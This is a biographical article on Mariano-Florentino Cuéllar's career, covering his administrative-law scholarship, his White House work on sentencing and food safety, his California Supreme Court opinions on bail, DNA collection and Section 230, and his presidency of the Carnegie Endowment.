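# The career of Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar: Stanford, the California Supreme Court, the Carnegie Endowment and Anthropic

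## What did Cuéllar do before he became a judge?

Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar is an American legal scholar and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Since August 2026 he has been the first chief global affairs officer of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude AI models. According to Anthropic's announcement of the hire, he leads its work on policy and its relations with governments worldwide. He reports to the company's president, Daniela Amodei, according to the Reuters report *Anthropic names global affairs chief to tackle AI policy* (Dastin, 2026). He is on leave from Stanford Law School, where he has spent most of his academic career.

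His main posts, in order:

- 1997–1999: senior adviser to the under secretary for enforcement, US Treasury
- 2000–2001: law clerk to Chief Judge Mary Schroeder, US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit
- 2001–2015: full-time faculty member, Stanford Law School
- 2008–2009: co-chair of the immigration policy group in Barack Obama's presidential transition
- 2009–2010: special assistant to the president at the Domestic Policy Council, the White House office that coordinates domestic policy across departments
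- 2010–2015: council member, Administrative Conference of the United States
- 2011–2013: co-chair, Equity and Excellence Commission, US Department of Education
- 2011–2013: co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC)
- 2013–2015: director of the Freeman Spogli Institute (FSI), Stanford's main institute for international affairs and CISAC's parent
- 2015–2021: justice, California Supreme Court
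- 2021–2026: president, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- January–August 2026: trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects members of the company's board
- Since August 2026: chief global affairs officer, Anthropic

Most of the dates before 2021 come from two versions of his curriculum vitae, Cuéllar (2015) and Cuéllar (2024). Some dates differ by a month between the two, and they sometimes describe the same job differently.

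### From the border to the Treasury

Cuéllar was born in Matamoros, Mexico, in 1972. In eighth grade he lived there and walked across the border bridge each morning to school in Brownsville, Texas, he told Stanford Magazine in *The Borderless View of Tino Cuellar* (2013). According to Stanford University's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to return to Stanford*, he moved with his family to California at 14 and became a US citizen at 21. The family settled in Calexico, opposite Mexicali, and he graduated from the public high school. When he was about 16, an officer stopped him while he was jogging near the border, asked for his papers and escorted him home to fetch them. He said the encounter left him with a lasting sense of how much discretion such officers had and how impossible their task was. He was already a professor studying these issues when he told the story, so it is best taken as his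 own explanation of his interests.

Cuéllar received a degree in government and political psychology from Harvard in 1993. He then alternated between law and political science, spending a year at Yale Law School and some time in Stanford's doctoral program before returning to Yale, where he received his law degree in 1997. He completed his Stanford doctorate in 2000. In the summer of 1994, he interned at the Domestic Policy Council. His dissertation, *The Rule of Law Is the Tip of the Iceberg*, was about what politicians do after someone else has interpreted the law, with cases from criminal procedure, international finance and federal preemption, the doctrine under which federal law displaces state law.

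After Yale and before finishing his doctorate, Cuéllar worked at the Treasury on money laundering and other financial crime. The department then had its own law enforcement arms, including the Secret Service and the Customs Service, whose work overlapped with the Justice Department's. Cuéllar said in 2015 that he had negotiated an agreement on which department's agents would investigate which money laundering cases. He also led a review of the Treasury's work against financial crime. In the title of a long 2003 article on the subject, he called the link between fighting money laundering and disrupting criminals' finances "tenuous". Before Stanford hired him in 2001, he clerked for a year in Phoenix for Schroeder, who headed the federal appeals court for the western states.

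### Who controls an agency

His main field at Stanford was administrative law, which governs how government agencies make rules, decide cases and are held accountable. For example, a statute may give the Treasury the power to make banks check new customers more closely, but leave the details open. The department normally has to publish a draft rule, let anyone comment on it and give reasons for the final version, a process known as notice and comment. A bank that thinks the rule is arbitrary can ask a court to strike it down. Much of a law's practical effect on bank customers is therefore decided after Congress has passed it. In 2003 Cuéllar published a case study of notice and comment under the USA Patriot Act, the counterterrorism law of 2001.

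He received tenure in 2007. By then he had written on refugee camps, the International Criminal Court, audits of executive discretion and the design of the Department of Homeland Security. Across these subjects, he kept asking who controls a public organization and how that control affects the law the organization carries out. He answered most fully in *Governing Security* (2013), a book about two federal agencies.

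In *Governing Security*, Cuéllar connects two uses of the word "security". Politicians try to secure control over agencies, and they also promise the public security, which they use to explain why the agencies need such power. Cuéllar argues that these efforts reinforce each other. A president who controls an agency can use it to promote a particular idea of security, and that idea then helps to justify the next reorganization.

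His main case is the little-remembered Federal Security Agency, which Franklin Roosevelt created in 1939. Cuéllar had already told its story at length in a 2009 article, *“Securing” the Nation*. Roosevelt was in a weak position because Congress had rejected his plan to reorganize the executive branch, along with a proposed Department of Public Welfare, and the Supreme Court had ruled that he could not freely dismiss members of independent commissions. In April 1939 Congress grudgingly gave him limited power to move bureaus around. Three weeks later he announced that he would bring half a dozen of them, dealing with health, education and economic security, into the new agency.

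By 1943 the new agency included the Public Health Service, the Social Security Board, the Office of Education and the Food and Drug Administration. It paid social security benefits and printed books for the blind. It also helped relocate Japanese Americans, trained workers for war industries and channeled White House money into secret research on biological weapons, although the United States had signed a treaty against their use. When Dwight Eisenhower took office in 1953, the agency had 38,000 employees, according to History News Network, and his advisers on government organization wanted a cabinet department to absorb it. That department was Health, Education, and Welfare, the forerunner of Health and Human Services.

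Cuéllar argued that Roosevelt, though politically weakened, pushed for the merger to gain control over the bureaus and win votes for social programs. The merger put a layer of political appointees and lawyers above bureaus that had been independent, like the Social Security Board, or stuck in unsympathetic departments, like the Public Health Service under a Treasury focused on money. It also gave moderate legislators who distrusted social programs but supported defense a reason to fund both, because the same agency handled both and called all of it security. Cuéllar doubted the usual explanation, efficiency, partly because Roosevelt disparaged it in private and partly because loyal cabinet members already supervised some of the bureaus he moved.

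He drew on White House records, the agency's files, budget figures and comparisons with other agencies. He found that the agency kept and even increased its budget during the war, while other domestic agencies faced cuts. This fits his account, but it also fits a simpler one, that a country at war needs doctors, clean food and trained workers whatever the agency is called. It is hard to know how the Public Health Service would have fared if it had stayed at the Treasury.

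The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that creating the cabinet department in 1953 had changed little, since each bureau kept its own culture and its own friends in Congress. Cuéllar argued that Wilson had looked at the wrong date. If the important change came in 1939, the bureaus had already spent fourteen years under common direction when Wilson's comparison began. This is a fair point about timing, but it leaves open how much the new layer of appointees influenced the bureaus' daily work.

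The second case is the Department of Homeland Security, which combined 22 agencies under George W. Bush after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Security was defined narrowly, around terrorism, yet the new department kept all its other duties. In Stanford Law School's *Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar Governing Security*, a 2013 profile, he blamed the government's poor response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 on a huge, recent reorganization, mixed instructions and too little money. He offered presidents what he called tentative advice, which was to avoid rushing such expansions, be clear about an agency's goals and supply resources along with duties. According to the profile, the idea for the book came together during his time in the White House, though some of it is older, since he had published on the politics of Homeland Security with Dara Cohen and Barry Weingast in 2006.

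*Choice*, a review journal for academic libraries, named *Governing Security* an Outstanding Academic Title for 2013, and Susan A. Smith wrote in *Law Library Journal* that its range of references suggested "a major work on American national security". The publisher's page for the book also carries praise from the sociologist Charles Perrow, the legal scholar Anne Joseph O'Connell and the Stanford historian David Kennedy, who had commented on a draft of the 2009 article. These quotations show that serious people in several fields admired the book, but the publisher chose them to sell it, so they don't show where specialists disagreed.

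### The White House, 2009 to 2010

Cuéllar chaired an immigration policy committee for Obama's 2008 campaign. During the transition, he co-chaired the immigration group with T. Alexander Aleinikoff, another law professor. Their staff reviewed the agencies that handled borders, citizenship and refugees, and drafted budgets and legislative proposals for the incoming administration.

He then joined the Domestic Policy Council as special assistant to the president for justice and regulatory policy. His portfolio covered criminal justice, civil rights, public health, food safety and immigration. The job was mostly getting departments with overlapping powers to agree, and sometimes deciding between them. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, for instance, he settled disputes among agencies over the safety of seafood, according to his 2015 CV. He also represented the council in the first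 Quadrennial Homeland Security Review, a strategic review of the field he had been writing about.

From the White House, Cuéllar coordinated the Food Safety Working Group, which Obama set up in March 2009 to bring together the agencies responsible for food safety. The Food and Drug Administration oversees most foods and the Department of Agriculture oversees meat and poultry, so different inspectors can be responsible for a frozen cheese pizza and a frozen pepperoni pizza. The secretaries of agriculture and of health and human services chaired the group. In July 2009 it recommended prioritizing prevention, improving surveillance and responding faster to outbreaks. Congress later wrote the emphasis on prevention into the Food Safety Modernization Act.

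The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 is the law from this period that is easiest to follow in numbers. Crack and powder cocaine are two forms of the same drug. Since 1986, federal law had required a minimum prison term for dealing in either one above a certain weight, but it set the weight for crack a hundred times lower. A far larger share of the people federal courts sentenced for crack than for powder were Black, and the disparity had become a symbol of unequal justice.

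| Minimum term for a first trafficking offense | Powder cocaine, before and after | Crack before the act | Crack after the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 500 grams | 5 grams | 28 grams |
| 10 years | 5,000 grams | 50 grams | 280 grams |

Under the old law, a judge had to sentence someone convicted of selling 20 grams of crack to at least five years in prison, but under the new law that weight triggers no minimum. For 60 grams of crack, the minimum fell from ten years to five. Selling 60 grams of powder cocaine triggered no such minimum under either law. The act cut the ratio between the powder and crack thresholds from 100 to 1 to about 18 to 1 (500 grams divided by 28). It also ended the five-year minimum for merely possessing more than five grams of crack.

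The administration had wanted to eliminate the disparity. The 18-to-1 ratio came from a Senate compromise in March 2010 between Dick Durbin, a Democrat whose bill would have made the thresholds equal, and Jeff Sessions, a Republican.

Sources differ on how much of this was Cuéllar's doing. Notices from the time establish little more than that he held the post. Stanford reported in March 2009 that the White House had asked him to serve, and the White House announced his next appointment in July 2010. Later biographies describe his work in more detail. Big Think's *Mariano-Florentino “Tino” Cuéllar*, from his years as co-director of CISAC, describes him as working on food safety and sentencing reform, among other issues. The biography on the Freeman Spogli Institute's *All FSI Multimedia* page credits him with negotiating provisions of the food safety act and of the Family Smoking Prevention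 and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, which gave the Food and Drug Administration authority over tobacco. In his 2015 CV, Cuéllar added sentencing legislation to the list and wrote that he had drafted provisions as well as negotiated them.

The description of his rank also changed. In 2015 Cuéllar wrote first that he had advised the president and senior officials, and then that he had led interagency teams. By 2024 he was described as having "led the White House Domestic Policy Council staff" working on the justice and regulatory agenda, and as having worked on the "passage and implementation" of the three acts and on repealing the ban on openly gay people serving in the military.

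These versions don't contradict one another, and a White House aide with this portfolio would ordinarily have worked on all four measures. But Cuéllar left in July 2010, and only the tobacco act, signed in June 2009, became law while he worked there. Obama signed the Fair Sentencing Act in August 2010, the military repeal that December and the food safety act in January 2011, so Cuéllar's contribution to those three as a White House official must have been in drafting and negotiation. He does not specify in either CV which clauses he drafted or what he won or gave up in the negotiations.

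### Two federal panels

In July 2010, the White House announced Cuéllar's appointment to the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a small independent agency that studies how other agencies make rules and decide cases. It recommends improvements but cannot impose them. Cuéllar was a natural fit as a scholar of administrative law, and he served on the council until he became a judge. His personal influence on its recommendations is hard to trace because the conference acts collectively.

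In 2011, Education Secretary Arne Duncan chose Cuéllar to co-chair the Equity and Excellence Commission, which Congress had called for. The commission studied why American children get such unequal schooling, focusing particularly on money. Local property taxes pay for a large share of public education, so a district with expensive houses can raise more per pupil at a lower tax rate than a poor district can.

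In February 2013 the 27 members delivered a unanimous report, *For Each and Every Child*. They urged states to calculate what it costs to give every student a real opportunity to learn, publish the figure and fund schools accordingly. They also called for stronger preparation and support for teachers, wider access to early childhood education, health and social services for students in poor communities, and clearer accountability when schools fail.

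Unanimity among 27 people on school finance was something of an achievement, and the chairs can take some of the credit. It is less clear what the report changed, since the commission could only advise, and states and localities provide roughly nine-tenths of the money for public schools. Cuéllar later wrote in his CV that Congress "partially enacted" the commission's roadmap in the Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, which replaced the No Child Left Behind Act, but he didn't name a provision. Many groups had been pressing for changes to the old law for years, so overlap between the report and the statute would not by itself show that the commission influenced Congress.

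### CISAC and FSI

While the commission was at work Cuéllar was also running part of Stanford. In 2011 he became co-director of CISAC alongside Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. The center's core business was nuclear and international security, and he helped to finance it. As Cuéllar recorded, he took over in 2011 as co-principal investigator on a $750,000 grant from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, and then led a $1 million grant for 2013 to 2015. (The corporation is a grant-making foundation, separate from the Carnegie Endowment that he later headed.)

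The project most clearly his own, an effort to rethink refugee settlements, cost far less. By 2012 Aleinikoff, his partner from the transition, was at the United Nations refugee agency, which asked Cuéllar for help. Cuéllar had written about violence and militarization in refugee camps. The agency had urban planners in mind, but he brought in architects from Ennead, the firm that designed a new law school building whose design committee he had sat on. One of them, Jeff Geisinger, worked without pay, visited a camp in Rwanda and helped draw up visual guidelines for schools and vocational centers that refugees and their neighbors could share. Stanford gave the work a $15,000 grant. In 2013 Stanford Magazine reported on the guidelines but not on any settlement built to them.

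In July 2013 he succeeded Gerhard Casper, a former president of Stanford, as director of FSI. His 2015 CV says he oversaw about 200 staff, some 45 faculty members, an annual budget of $33 million and an endowment of more than $200 million. The 2024 version lists a budget of $35 million and about 50 faculty for the same job, so the difference doesn't show that the institute grew. Stanford Law School counted 11 centers and programs at the institute shortly before he took over, and Cuéllar later counted 12.

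Stanford University credits Cuéllar with launching initiatives on global poverty and cybersecurity. The poverty initiative, which he co-directed from 2013, brought in the business school to encourage applied research. He also wrote about expanding research on nuclear security, health policy, migration and Latin America, but gave no before-and-after figures.

In 2014 Cuéllar became faculty director of the Stanford Cyber Initiative, a university-wide program. His interest in the field was an old one, and in 2001 he had published a chapter on civil aviation treaties as a model for international cooperation against cybercrime. Governor Jerry Brown nominated him to the California Supreme Court the same year he became director. In November he was still presenting the initiative's goals and principles to FSI's advisory board, but he was sworn in as a justice in the first week of January 2015, so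 the program did most of its work under other people.

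## What kind of justice was he on the California Supreme Court?

California's governor appoints the seven justices of the state supreme court, but voters decide whether they stay. The governor first sends a candidate's name to a State Bar commission of lawyers and members of the public. The commission investigates the candidate and rates them exceptionally well qualified, well qualified, qualified or not qualified. The governor can ignore the rating, according to Ballotpedia's *Mariano Florentino Cuéllar*. A separate three-member commission then confirms or rejects the nominee. At the next election for governor, voters choose yes or no, with no rival on the ballot. A full term lasts 12 years.

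Jerry Brown had Cuéllar on his short list for the court in 2011 but chose another law professor, Goodwin Liu. In July 2014 Brown nominated Cuéllar to replace Marvin Baxter, a retiring conservative, and the State Bar's evaluators gave Cuéllar their top rating. On August 28 Chief Justice Tani Cantil-Sakauye, Attorney General Kamala Harris and senior appeals court judge Joan Dempsey Klein confirmed him unanimously, according to *Cuéllar confirmed; election next* (2014) on At the Lectern, a blog about the court published by the law firm Horvitz & Levy. Three lawyers spoke for him at the hour-long hearing and nobody spoke against him, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Stanford law professor approved for spot on California Supreme Court* (2014).

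Most new justices join the court at this point and face the voters later. Baxter was staying until his term ended, so Cuéllar had to win the November vote first. About two-thirds of voters approved him, and he took office on January 5, 2015.

Cuéllar had never been a judge before Brown appointed him. His entry in the official voter guide, the California Secretary of State's *Justices of the Supreme Court*, lists teaching, government posts and a clerkship. The Los Angeles Times editorial *With Cuéllar, Brown makes another solid choice for state's high court* (2014) praised Brown for picking moderately liberal jurists whose backgrounds reflected the state's diversity. It also recalled the appointments he made when he was first governor. In 1977 Brown had made Rose Bird chief justice, though she had never been a judge either, and in 1986 voters removed her and two of his other appointees, largely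 over the death penalty.

An argument against appointing a professor to the California Supreme Court is lack of trial experience. The court spends much of its time reviewing trials, including every one that ends in a death sentence. Critics loudly made a similar complaint about Brown's next nominee, the 38-year-old government lawyer Leondra Kruger, as Green (2014) reported in the Daily Journal, and it applied equally to Cuéllar. Once Kruger joined, three of the seven justices had never been judges before joining the court.

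### Bail and the Humphrey case

Cuéllar's best-known opinion is about people who stay in jail before trial because they can't afford bail. Bail is money or property that a defendant puts up and loses if he fails to return to court. Most people who make bail pay a bond company a nonrefundable fee, usually about 10 percent of the bail, to put it up for them.

In May 2017 San Francisco police arrested Kenneth Humphrey, who was 66. A 79-year-old man in the same senior home said Humphrey had followed him into his apartment, threatened to put a pillowcase over his head, taken $7 and a bottle of cologne, and moved his walker out of reach. Humphrey had four earlier convictions for robbery or attempted robbery, the latest from 1992. The judge set bail at $600,000, the figure in the county's schedule, then cut it to $350,000 on condition that Humphrey enter a residential treatment program. A bond for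 the lower amount would have cost about $35,000. His lawyer said Humphrey couldn't pay and so couldn't enter the program. The judge didn't comment on that or consider whether release without money bail would be safe enough.

In 2018 a state appeals court ordered a new hearing. This time the judge released Humphrey with electronic monitoring, a place in a treatment program and an order to stay away from the other man. Neither side appealed, but the Supreme Court took up the case to settle the law for the whole state.

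The California Supreme Court decided *In re Humphrey* unanimously in March 2021. Cuéllar started from *Bearden v. Georgia*, a 1983 case about a man on probation whom Georgia had imprisoned because he couldn't pay a fine and restitution. Relying on equal protection and due process together, the US Supreme Court held that a state may not do this to someone who has made a genuine effort to pay, unless no other punishment is adequate. Cuéllar applied the same reasoning to people awaiting trial, who haven't been convicted and whom the state has no right to punish. He argued that a judge who doesn't ask what someone can pay can't know whether the bail is in effect an order to keep that person in jail.

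Two district attorneys argued that the only part of the federal constitution that applied was the Eighth Amendment, which forbids excessive bail. Cuéllar answered that Humphrey was objecting to how the judge had set the amount, not claiming that it was too high.

Under the ruling, a judge who sets bail has to work through these steps:

1. If the defendant poses little risk of fleeing or hurting anyone, the judge may release him on his promise to return, with suitable conditions.
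2. If there is a real risk, the judge considers conditions that cost no money, such as electronic monitoring, check-ins or drug treatment.
3. If money bail still seems reasonably necessary, the judge asks what the defendant can pay and sets an amount he can reasonably afford, unless there is a valid basis for detaining him.
4. To keep him in jail, the judge must find clear and convincing evidence that nothing less would protect the victim and the public or bring him back to court, and must put the reasons on the record.

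The ruling left money bail in place. The legislature had voted to abolish it in 2018, but 56 percent of voters rejected that law in November 2020, according to PPIC, a California policy research institute. Cuéllar also left open when a judge may refuse bail altogether, because two clauses of the state constitution seemed to conflict on this point.

The ruling's effect in the courtrooms is less clear. *Coming Up Short* (Virani, Campos-Bui et al., 2022) examined records from all 58 counties and surveyed defense lawyers. Eighteen months after the ruling, it found no evidence that fewer people were in jail awaiting trial, that bail had become cheaper or that detention had become shorter. In a follow-up, Campos-Bui, Wallace and Virani relayed reports from defense lawyers that judges were refusing bail outright more often, which made some lawyers reluctant to invoke *Humphrey*. California's bail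 data are poor, and the pandemic had already changed the number of people in jail, so the researchers could have missed a modest effect, but they are unlikely to have missed the large drop that supporters expected.

The evidence from San Francisco is more encouraging. Courts there had followed the appeals court's version of the rule since January 2018. Lacoe, Skog and Bird (2025) found in *Bail reform and pretrial release* that the pretrial detention rate fell by 11 percent. Among defendants released before trial, the conviction rate fell by 3 percentage points, mainly because plea bargains became less common. New arrests showed no consistent change. But San Francisco also spent more on supervision programs, so counties without them may not see the same results.

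The opinion itself was part of the problem. Appeals courts disagreed over whether *Humphrey* ever allowed bail above a defendant's means. According to The Marshall Project's *Did the California Supreme Court Just Remake the State's Bail System?* (2026), judges would set high bail, say they had considered what the defendant could pay, and still call the amount the least restrictive option.

The Supreme Court settled this in April 2026, in the case of a man who had tried to buy a hamburger with lost credit cards. He had 64 earlier convictions. A judge first set his bail at $75,000, then refused bail. In *In re Kowalczyk*, Chief Justice Patricia Guerrero (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that judges may refuse bail only in the kinds of cases the constitution lists, which are capital crimes and felonies involving violence, sexual assault or threats of serious harm. In other cases, they must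 generally set bail at an amount that is "reasonably attainable" for the defendant, a conclusion she said *Humphrey* had largely dictated. Joshua Martin, a prosecutor in the county where the case began, told The Marshall Project that judges still have to work out what the phrase means.

### DNA and online reviews

Cuéllar's two main opinions on technology were both dissents. One was in the case of Mark Buza. In 2009, an officer saw Buza running from a San Francisco police car whose tires were burning. At the jail, he refused to swab his cheek for a DNA sample, which a 2004 ballot measure required from every adult arrested for a felony. A jury convicted him of arson and of refusing to give the sample. While he was appealing, the US Supreme Court upheld a narrower Maryland law on DNA collection.

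In *People v. Buza* (2018), the California Supreme Court upheld the conviction 4–3. In the majority opinion, Justice Kruger compared the swab to fingerprinting and limited the ruling to people validly arrested for a serious offense.

Cuéllar objected that the majority had treated the Maryland case as its starting point and then looked for reasons to depart from it. California's constitution names privacy as a right, and he thought the state's judges had to decide for themselves what that right covers. He also doubted the state's claim that it needed the samples to confirm who arrestees were and to help decide on bail. A DNA profile took about 30 days to produce, by which time many arrestees had gone home, while a fingerprint check took about 27 minutes.

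The majority replied that a late match could still lead a jail to move a prisoner or a judge to reconsider his release. Cuéllar answered that nobody had shown how often this happened. He was also troubled that people who were never convicted had to apply to have their DNA removed. About a third of the more than 200,000 people arrested for felonies in California each year are acquitted or never charged, according to state figures in Governing. Kruger did not decide the issue for these people, since Buza was guilty. SCOCAblog's *Opinion Analysis* sided with the dissenters, calling the case a missed chance to reassert the independence of the state constitution.

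*Hassell v. Bird*, also from 2018, was about an order to remove reviews from Yelp. Dawn Hassell, a lawyer, sued a former client, Ava Bird, over the reviews. Bird never answered the suit, so Hassell won by default. The judge awarded her more than $550,000 and ordered Bird and Yelp to remove the reviews. Hassell had deliberately not sued Yelp, because it would have defended itself with Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users post.

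In *Hassell v. Bird*, Cantil-Sakauye wrote for three justices that section 230 barred the order requiring Yelp to remove the reviews. Kruger supplied the fourth vote for Yelp, mainly because the court had issued the order without first hearing from the company. Cuéllar dissented. He read section 230 as protecting websites from lawsuits that would hold them liable for someone else's words. Hassell had made no claim against Yelp, and a court had already found the reviews defamatory. Courts have long been able to enforce orders against outsiders who help a defendant disobey, and he saw nothing in the statute that exempted websites.

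His dissent supported Hassell only in part. He wrote that the trial judge had not made clear enough findings that Yelp had helped Bird, and that a website needed notice and a chance to take part. Paul Alan Levy noted on a Public Citizen blog that the dissent didn't argue for upholding the appeals court outright.

EFF, a digital rights group, welcomed Yelp's victory as a defense of online speech. Its worry about the case was understandable, because Hassell won after Bird never appeared and no one defended the reviews at trial. If such a judgment can bind a website, a business can get criticism removed by suing a customer who doesn't appear in court. Cuéllar's safeguards would reduce this danger, but a website with millions of reviews has little reason to defend any one of them.

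Cantil-Sakauye complained that Cuéllar's dissent misstated her views in "numerous instances". In *The California Supreme Court Didn't Ruin Section 230 (Today)* (2018), Eric Goldman described the exchange as unusually public.

### The powers of governors and voters

Cuéllar had spent much of his academic career studying who controls public institutions. *United Auburn Indian Community v. Newsom* (2020) raised a question of that kind. Federal law allows a tribe to open a casino on some newly acquired land only if the state's governor agrees. Brown had agreed to one for the Enterprise Rancheria of Maidu Indians, and another tribe sued to stop it. California's constitution didn't mention a power to agree to such casinos.

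Cuéllar (2020) held for a 5–2 majority in *United Auburn Indian Community of the Auburn Rancheria v. Newsom* that the governor had this power anyway. He reasoned that governors had long given similar consents under other federal laws, that the legislature expected them to represent the state in dealings with Washington, and that nothing expressly forbade the governor's consent. At the Lectern (2020) reported that he placed the case in a "zone of twilight" between the governor's powers and the legislature's. Cantil-Sakauye and Liu dissented.

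The ruling gave governors only limited power. The California Court of Appeal (2021) considered a casino in Madera that the governor had also consented to. Voters had rejected the state's gambling agreement for that site in 2014, and the court held that this vote had canceled the governor's consent.

In *California Cannabis Coalition v. City of Upland* (2017), campaigners wanted a special election on allowing marijuana dispensaries in Upland, each of which would pay the city $75,000 a year. The city treated the payment as a tax. Under a 1996 constitutional amendment, a general tax that a "local government" imposes has to wait for a general election. Cuéllar held that the phrase didn't cover taxes that citizens propose themselves. He wrote that voters can limit their own power, "tying themselves to the proverbial mast as Ulysses did", but only with a measure "unambiguous in its purpose". At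 the Lectern's *Supreme Court hits a Homer in loosening restrictions on taxing by initiative* (2017) puns on the Ulysses reference in its title.

Kruger and Liu thought this reading was wrong. In a passage that the Federalist Society quoted, they wrote that "a local government tax is a local government tax", however it came to be law. They asked what authority the court had to dictate the words voters must use. Business groups were more worried about the rule that many local taxes need two-thirds of the vote. CalChamber Alert's *State Supreme Court Ruling May Threaten Longstanding Local Taxpayer Protections* called the decision narrow and left to future cases the question of whether that rule applied to citizens' initiatives. Appeals courts have since relied on *Upland* to let citizens' initiatives pass such taxes with a simple majority, as business groups had feared.

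### Who pays for harm

*T.H. v. Novartis* (2017) began with a pregnant woman who took a generic drug, terbutaline, to delay labor in 2007. Her twins later sued Novartis, claiming that the drug had damaged their brains. Novartis hadn't made the pills she took, but it had made the brand-name version until it sold the rights to another company in 2001. Federal law requires generic drugs to carry the same warnings as the brand-name product, so a generic manufacturer can't add a warning on its own.

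All seven justices agreed that a brand-name drug company can owe a duty to people who take the generic version. Cuéllar and three others also let the claim against Novartis proceed, although the company had sold its rights to the drug six years before the woman took it. He reasoned that if the label was misleading when Novartis sold the rights, the company could have foreseen that the next owner would keep using it. Justice Carol Corrigan objected that by 2007 the new owner, not Novartis, controlled the label.

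He reached the opposite result in the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). A storage well at Aliso Canyon, near Los Angeles, leaked gas for about four months from October 2015, and thousands of residents moved out. Local businesses that had lost customers sued the gas company for negligence. Writing for a unanimous court, Cuéllar held that the businesses couldn't recover purely financial losses without property damage, injury or a special relationship with the company.

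The businesses argued that their losses were easy to foresee, as they surely were. But when a restaurant loses customers, its suppliers lose orders and their drivers lose hours. The businesses had limited their claim to firms within five miles of the leak, though a shop just outside that area could have lost as much. Cuéllar wrote that ripple effects on this scale "defy judicial creation of more finely tuned rules". In *Novartis* the alleged injury was physical and the possible victims were people who took one drug, so he could extend liability without inviting claims from businesses across a whole region. Under the gas ruling, the company didn't have to pay these businesses for a large part of the harm they said it had caused.

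### Practical or ideological?

Admirers describe Cuéllar as a practical judge rather than an ideological one, and his colleagues' votes partly support this. In *Upland*, both dissenters were fellow Brown appointees. In *United Auburn*, he disagreed with Liu and with Cantil-Sakauye, whom a Republican governor had appointed. He dissented alone in 2017, when Liu wrote for the court that San Diego's regional planners had adequately disclosed how their transport plan would affect greenhouse gas emissions.

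The technology cases look more partisan. Ifrah Law (2018) noted that in *Hassell* the three justices in the leading opinion were Republican appointees, while Brown had appointed the dissenters. Yet Kruger, also a Brown appointee, cast the deciding vote against Cuéllar in both *Hassell* and *Buza*. These are the cases that attracted attention, and most of the court's decisions in those years were unanimous. The cases suggest that Cuéllar was a moderately liberal judge who sided with arrestees and injured people more readily than some of his colleagues and worried about whether a rule could work.

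### Interpreters, and an early exit

Outside his own cases, Cuéllar's main project was language access. Californians facing criminal charges had long had a right to an interpreter, but in civil cases such as evictions and custody disputes, people who spoke little English often had to rely on relatives. In January 2015 the Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, adopted a plan with 75 recommendations, aimed at providing interpreters in all proceedings. Cantil-Sakauye chose Cuéllar to lead the task force to carry it out. Courts extended interpreting to many more civil cases, though this also depended on funding from the legislature and the supply of qualified interpreters, neither of which he controlled.

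After Justice Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, commentators named Cuéllar as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. President Obama chose Merrick Garland, and the Senate never voted on him.

Cuéllar left the California Supreme Court at the end of October 2021 to become president of the Carnegie Endowment. He had served for more than six years, according to At the Lectern's *Former Justice Cuéllar takes new corporate AI position* (2026). His term had more than five years left. Governor Gavin Newsom filled the seat with Guerrero, then an appeals court judge. She became chief justice in 2023 and later wrote the ruling that settled what *Humphrey* had left open.

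## What did he do at the Carnegie Endowment and on the boards he joined?

The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is a research institution based in Washington. The steel magnate Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910 with $10 million in bonds and told its trustees to "hasten the abolition of international war". By 2022 it had more than 150 scholars in 20 countries. They publish studies, brief officials and run "track II" dialogues, which are unofficial talks between people who know their governments' thinking but can't make commitments on their behalf.

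Carnegie takes no institutional positions, so its president has little say over the conclusions of its papers. He has more influence over which scholars it hires, which subjects get a program and where it has offices. The trustees appoint him and oversee the budget.

Carnegie's money comes mainly from gifts and its own investments. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *2024 Annual Report* (2024), donors contributed $54.6 million in the year to June 2024, and Carnegie drew $17.3 million from its investments for its operations. The US government provided $0.9 million.

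### A judge succeeds a diplomat

In September 2021 the Carnegie Endowment (2021) announced that Cuéllar would become its president on November 1. He succeeded William Burns, a career diplomat who had left that spring to run the CIA. Penny Pritzker, the board's chair and a former commerce secretary, praised Cuéllar's commitment to new policy ideas and said his varied career suited the job. Robert Zoellick, a trustee and former president of the World Bank, pointed to his work in law, policy and research, and to his "quintessentially American immigrant story".

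Neither of them mentioned diplomatic experience, and Cuéllar had little. His best preparation was running FSI, which also combined regional research with nuclear security and global health. Pritzker already knew him because they had served together on the Harvard Corporation since 2019.

He changed the senior staff quickly. Tax filings in ProPublica's *Carnegie Endowment For International Peace* show that within about a year, the heads of research and communications, the chief operating officer and the chief financial officer had all left those posts. Such turnover is fairly normal under a new president, and Thomas Carothers, the former head of research, stayed on as a scholar. Some of the new trustees of 2022 came from circles Cuéllar knew. Susan Liautaud chaired FSI's advisory council, and Boon Hwee Koh had served with him on the Hewlett Foundation's board.

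### Moscow, Berlin and Singapore

Cuéllar had been president for less than four months when Russia invaded Ukraine. In April 2022 the Russian government forced Carnegie to close its Moscow center, which had employed Russian scholars in Russia since the 1990s. Probably no president could have kept it open.

The center's scholars launched an online publication, *Carnegie Politika*, and in April 2023 Carnegie opened a Russia Eurasia Center in Berlin under Alexander Gabuev. The Berlin scholars now have to reach Russians mostly through the internet. Carnegie reported that their YouTube channel drew more than 2.5 million views in its first eight months, though the figure doesn't show how many of the viewers were in Russia.

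The Russian government declared Carnegie a "foreign agent" in 2023 and an "undesirable organization" in 2024, which exposes Russians who take part in its work to prosecution. The Moscow center had received foreign money, which Carnegie disclosed. The Carnegie Endowment's *2022 Annual Report* (2022) lists the US embassy in Moscow, the European Union's delegation there and the Swedish foreign ministry as donors. The Russian government has also used the "foreign agent" label against much of the country's independent press.

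Carnegie also moved the base of its China center, which had opened at Tsinghua University in Beijing in 2010. By 2024 Carnegie had registered the center in Singapore and was adding scholars from Southeast Asia. The center kept its Chinese partners, and in September 2024 Carnegie scholars joined Tsinghua's security center for a US–China dialogue in Beijing.

In its current biography of Cuéllar, Stanford Law School credits Carnegie with "new global centers" under his leadership. This is true in a limited sense. The Berlin center replaced the one in Moscow, and Singapore became the base of an existing center. In the third new location, Palo Alto, Carnegie brought back the West Coast office it had promised to "reopen" when it hired him.

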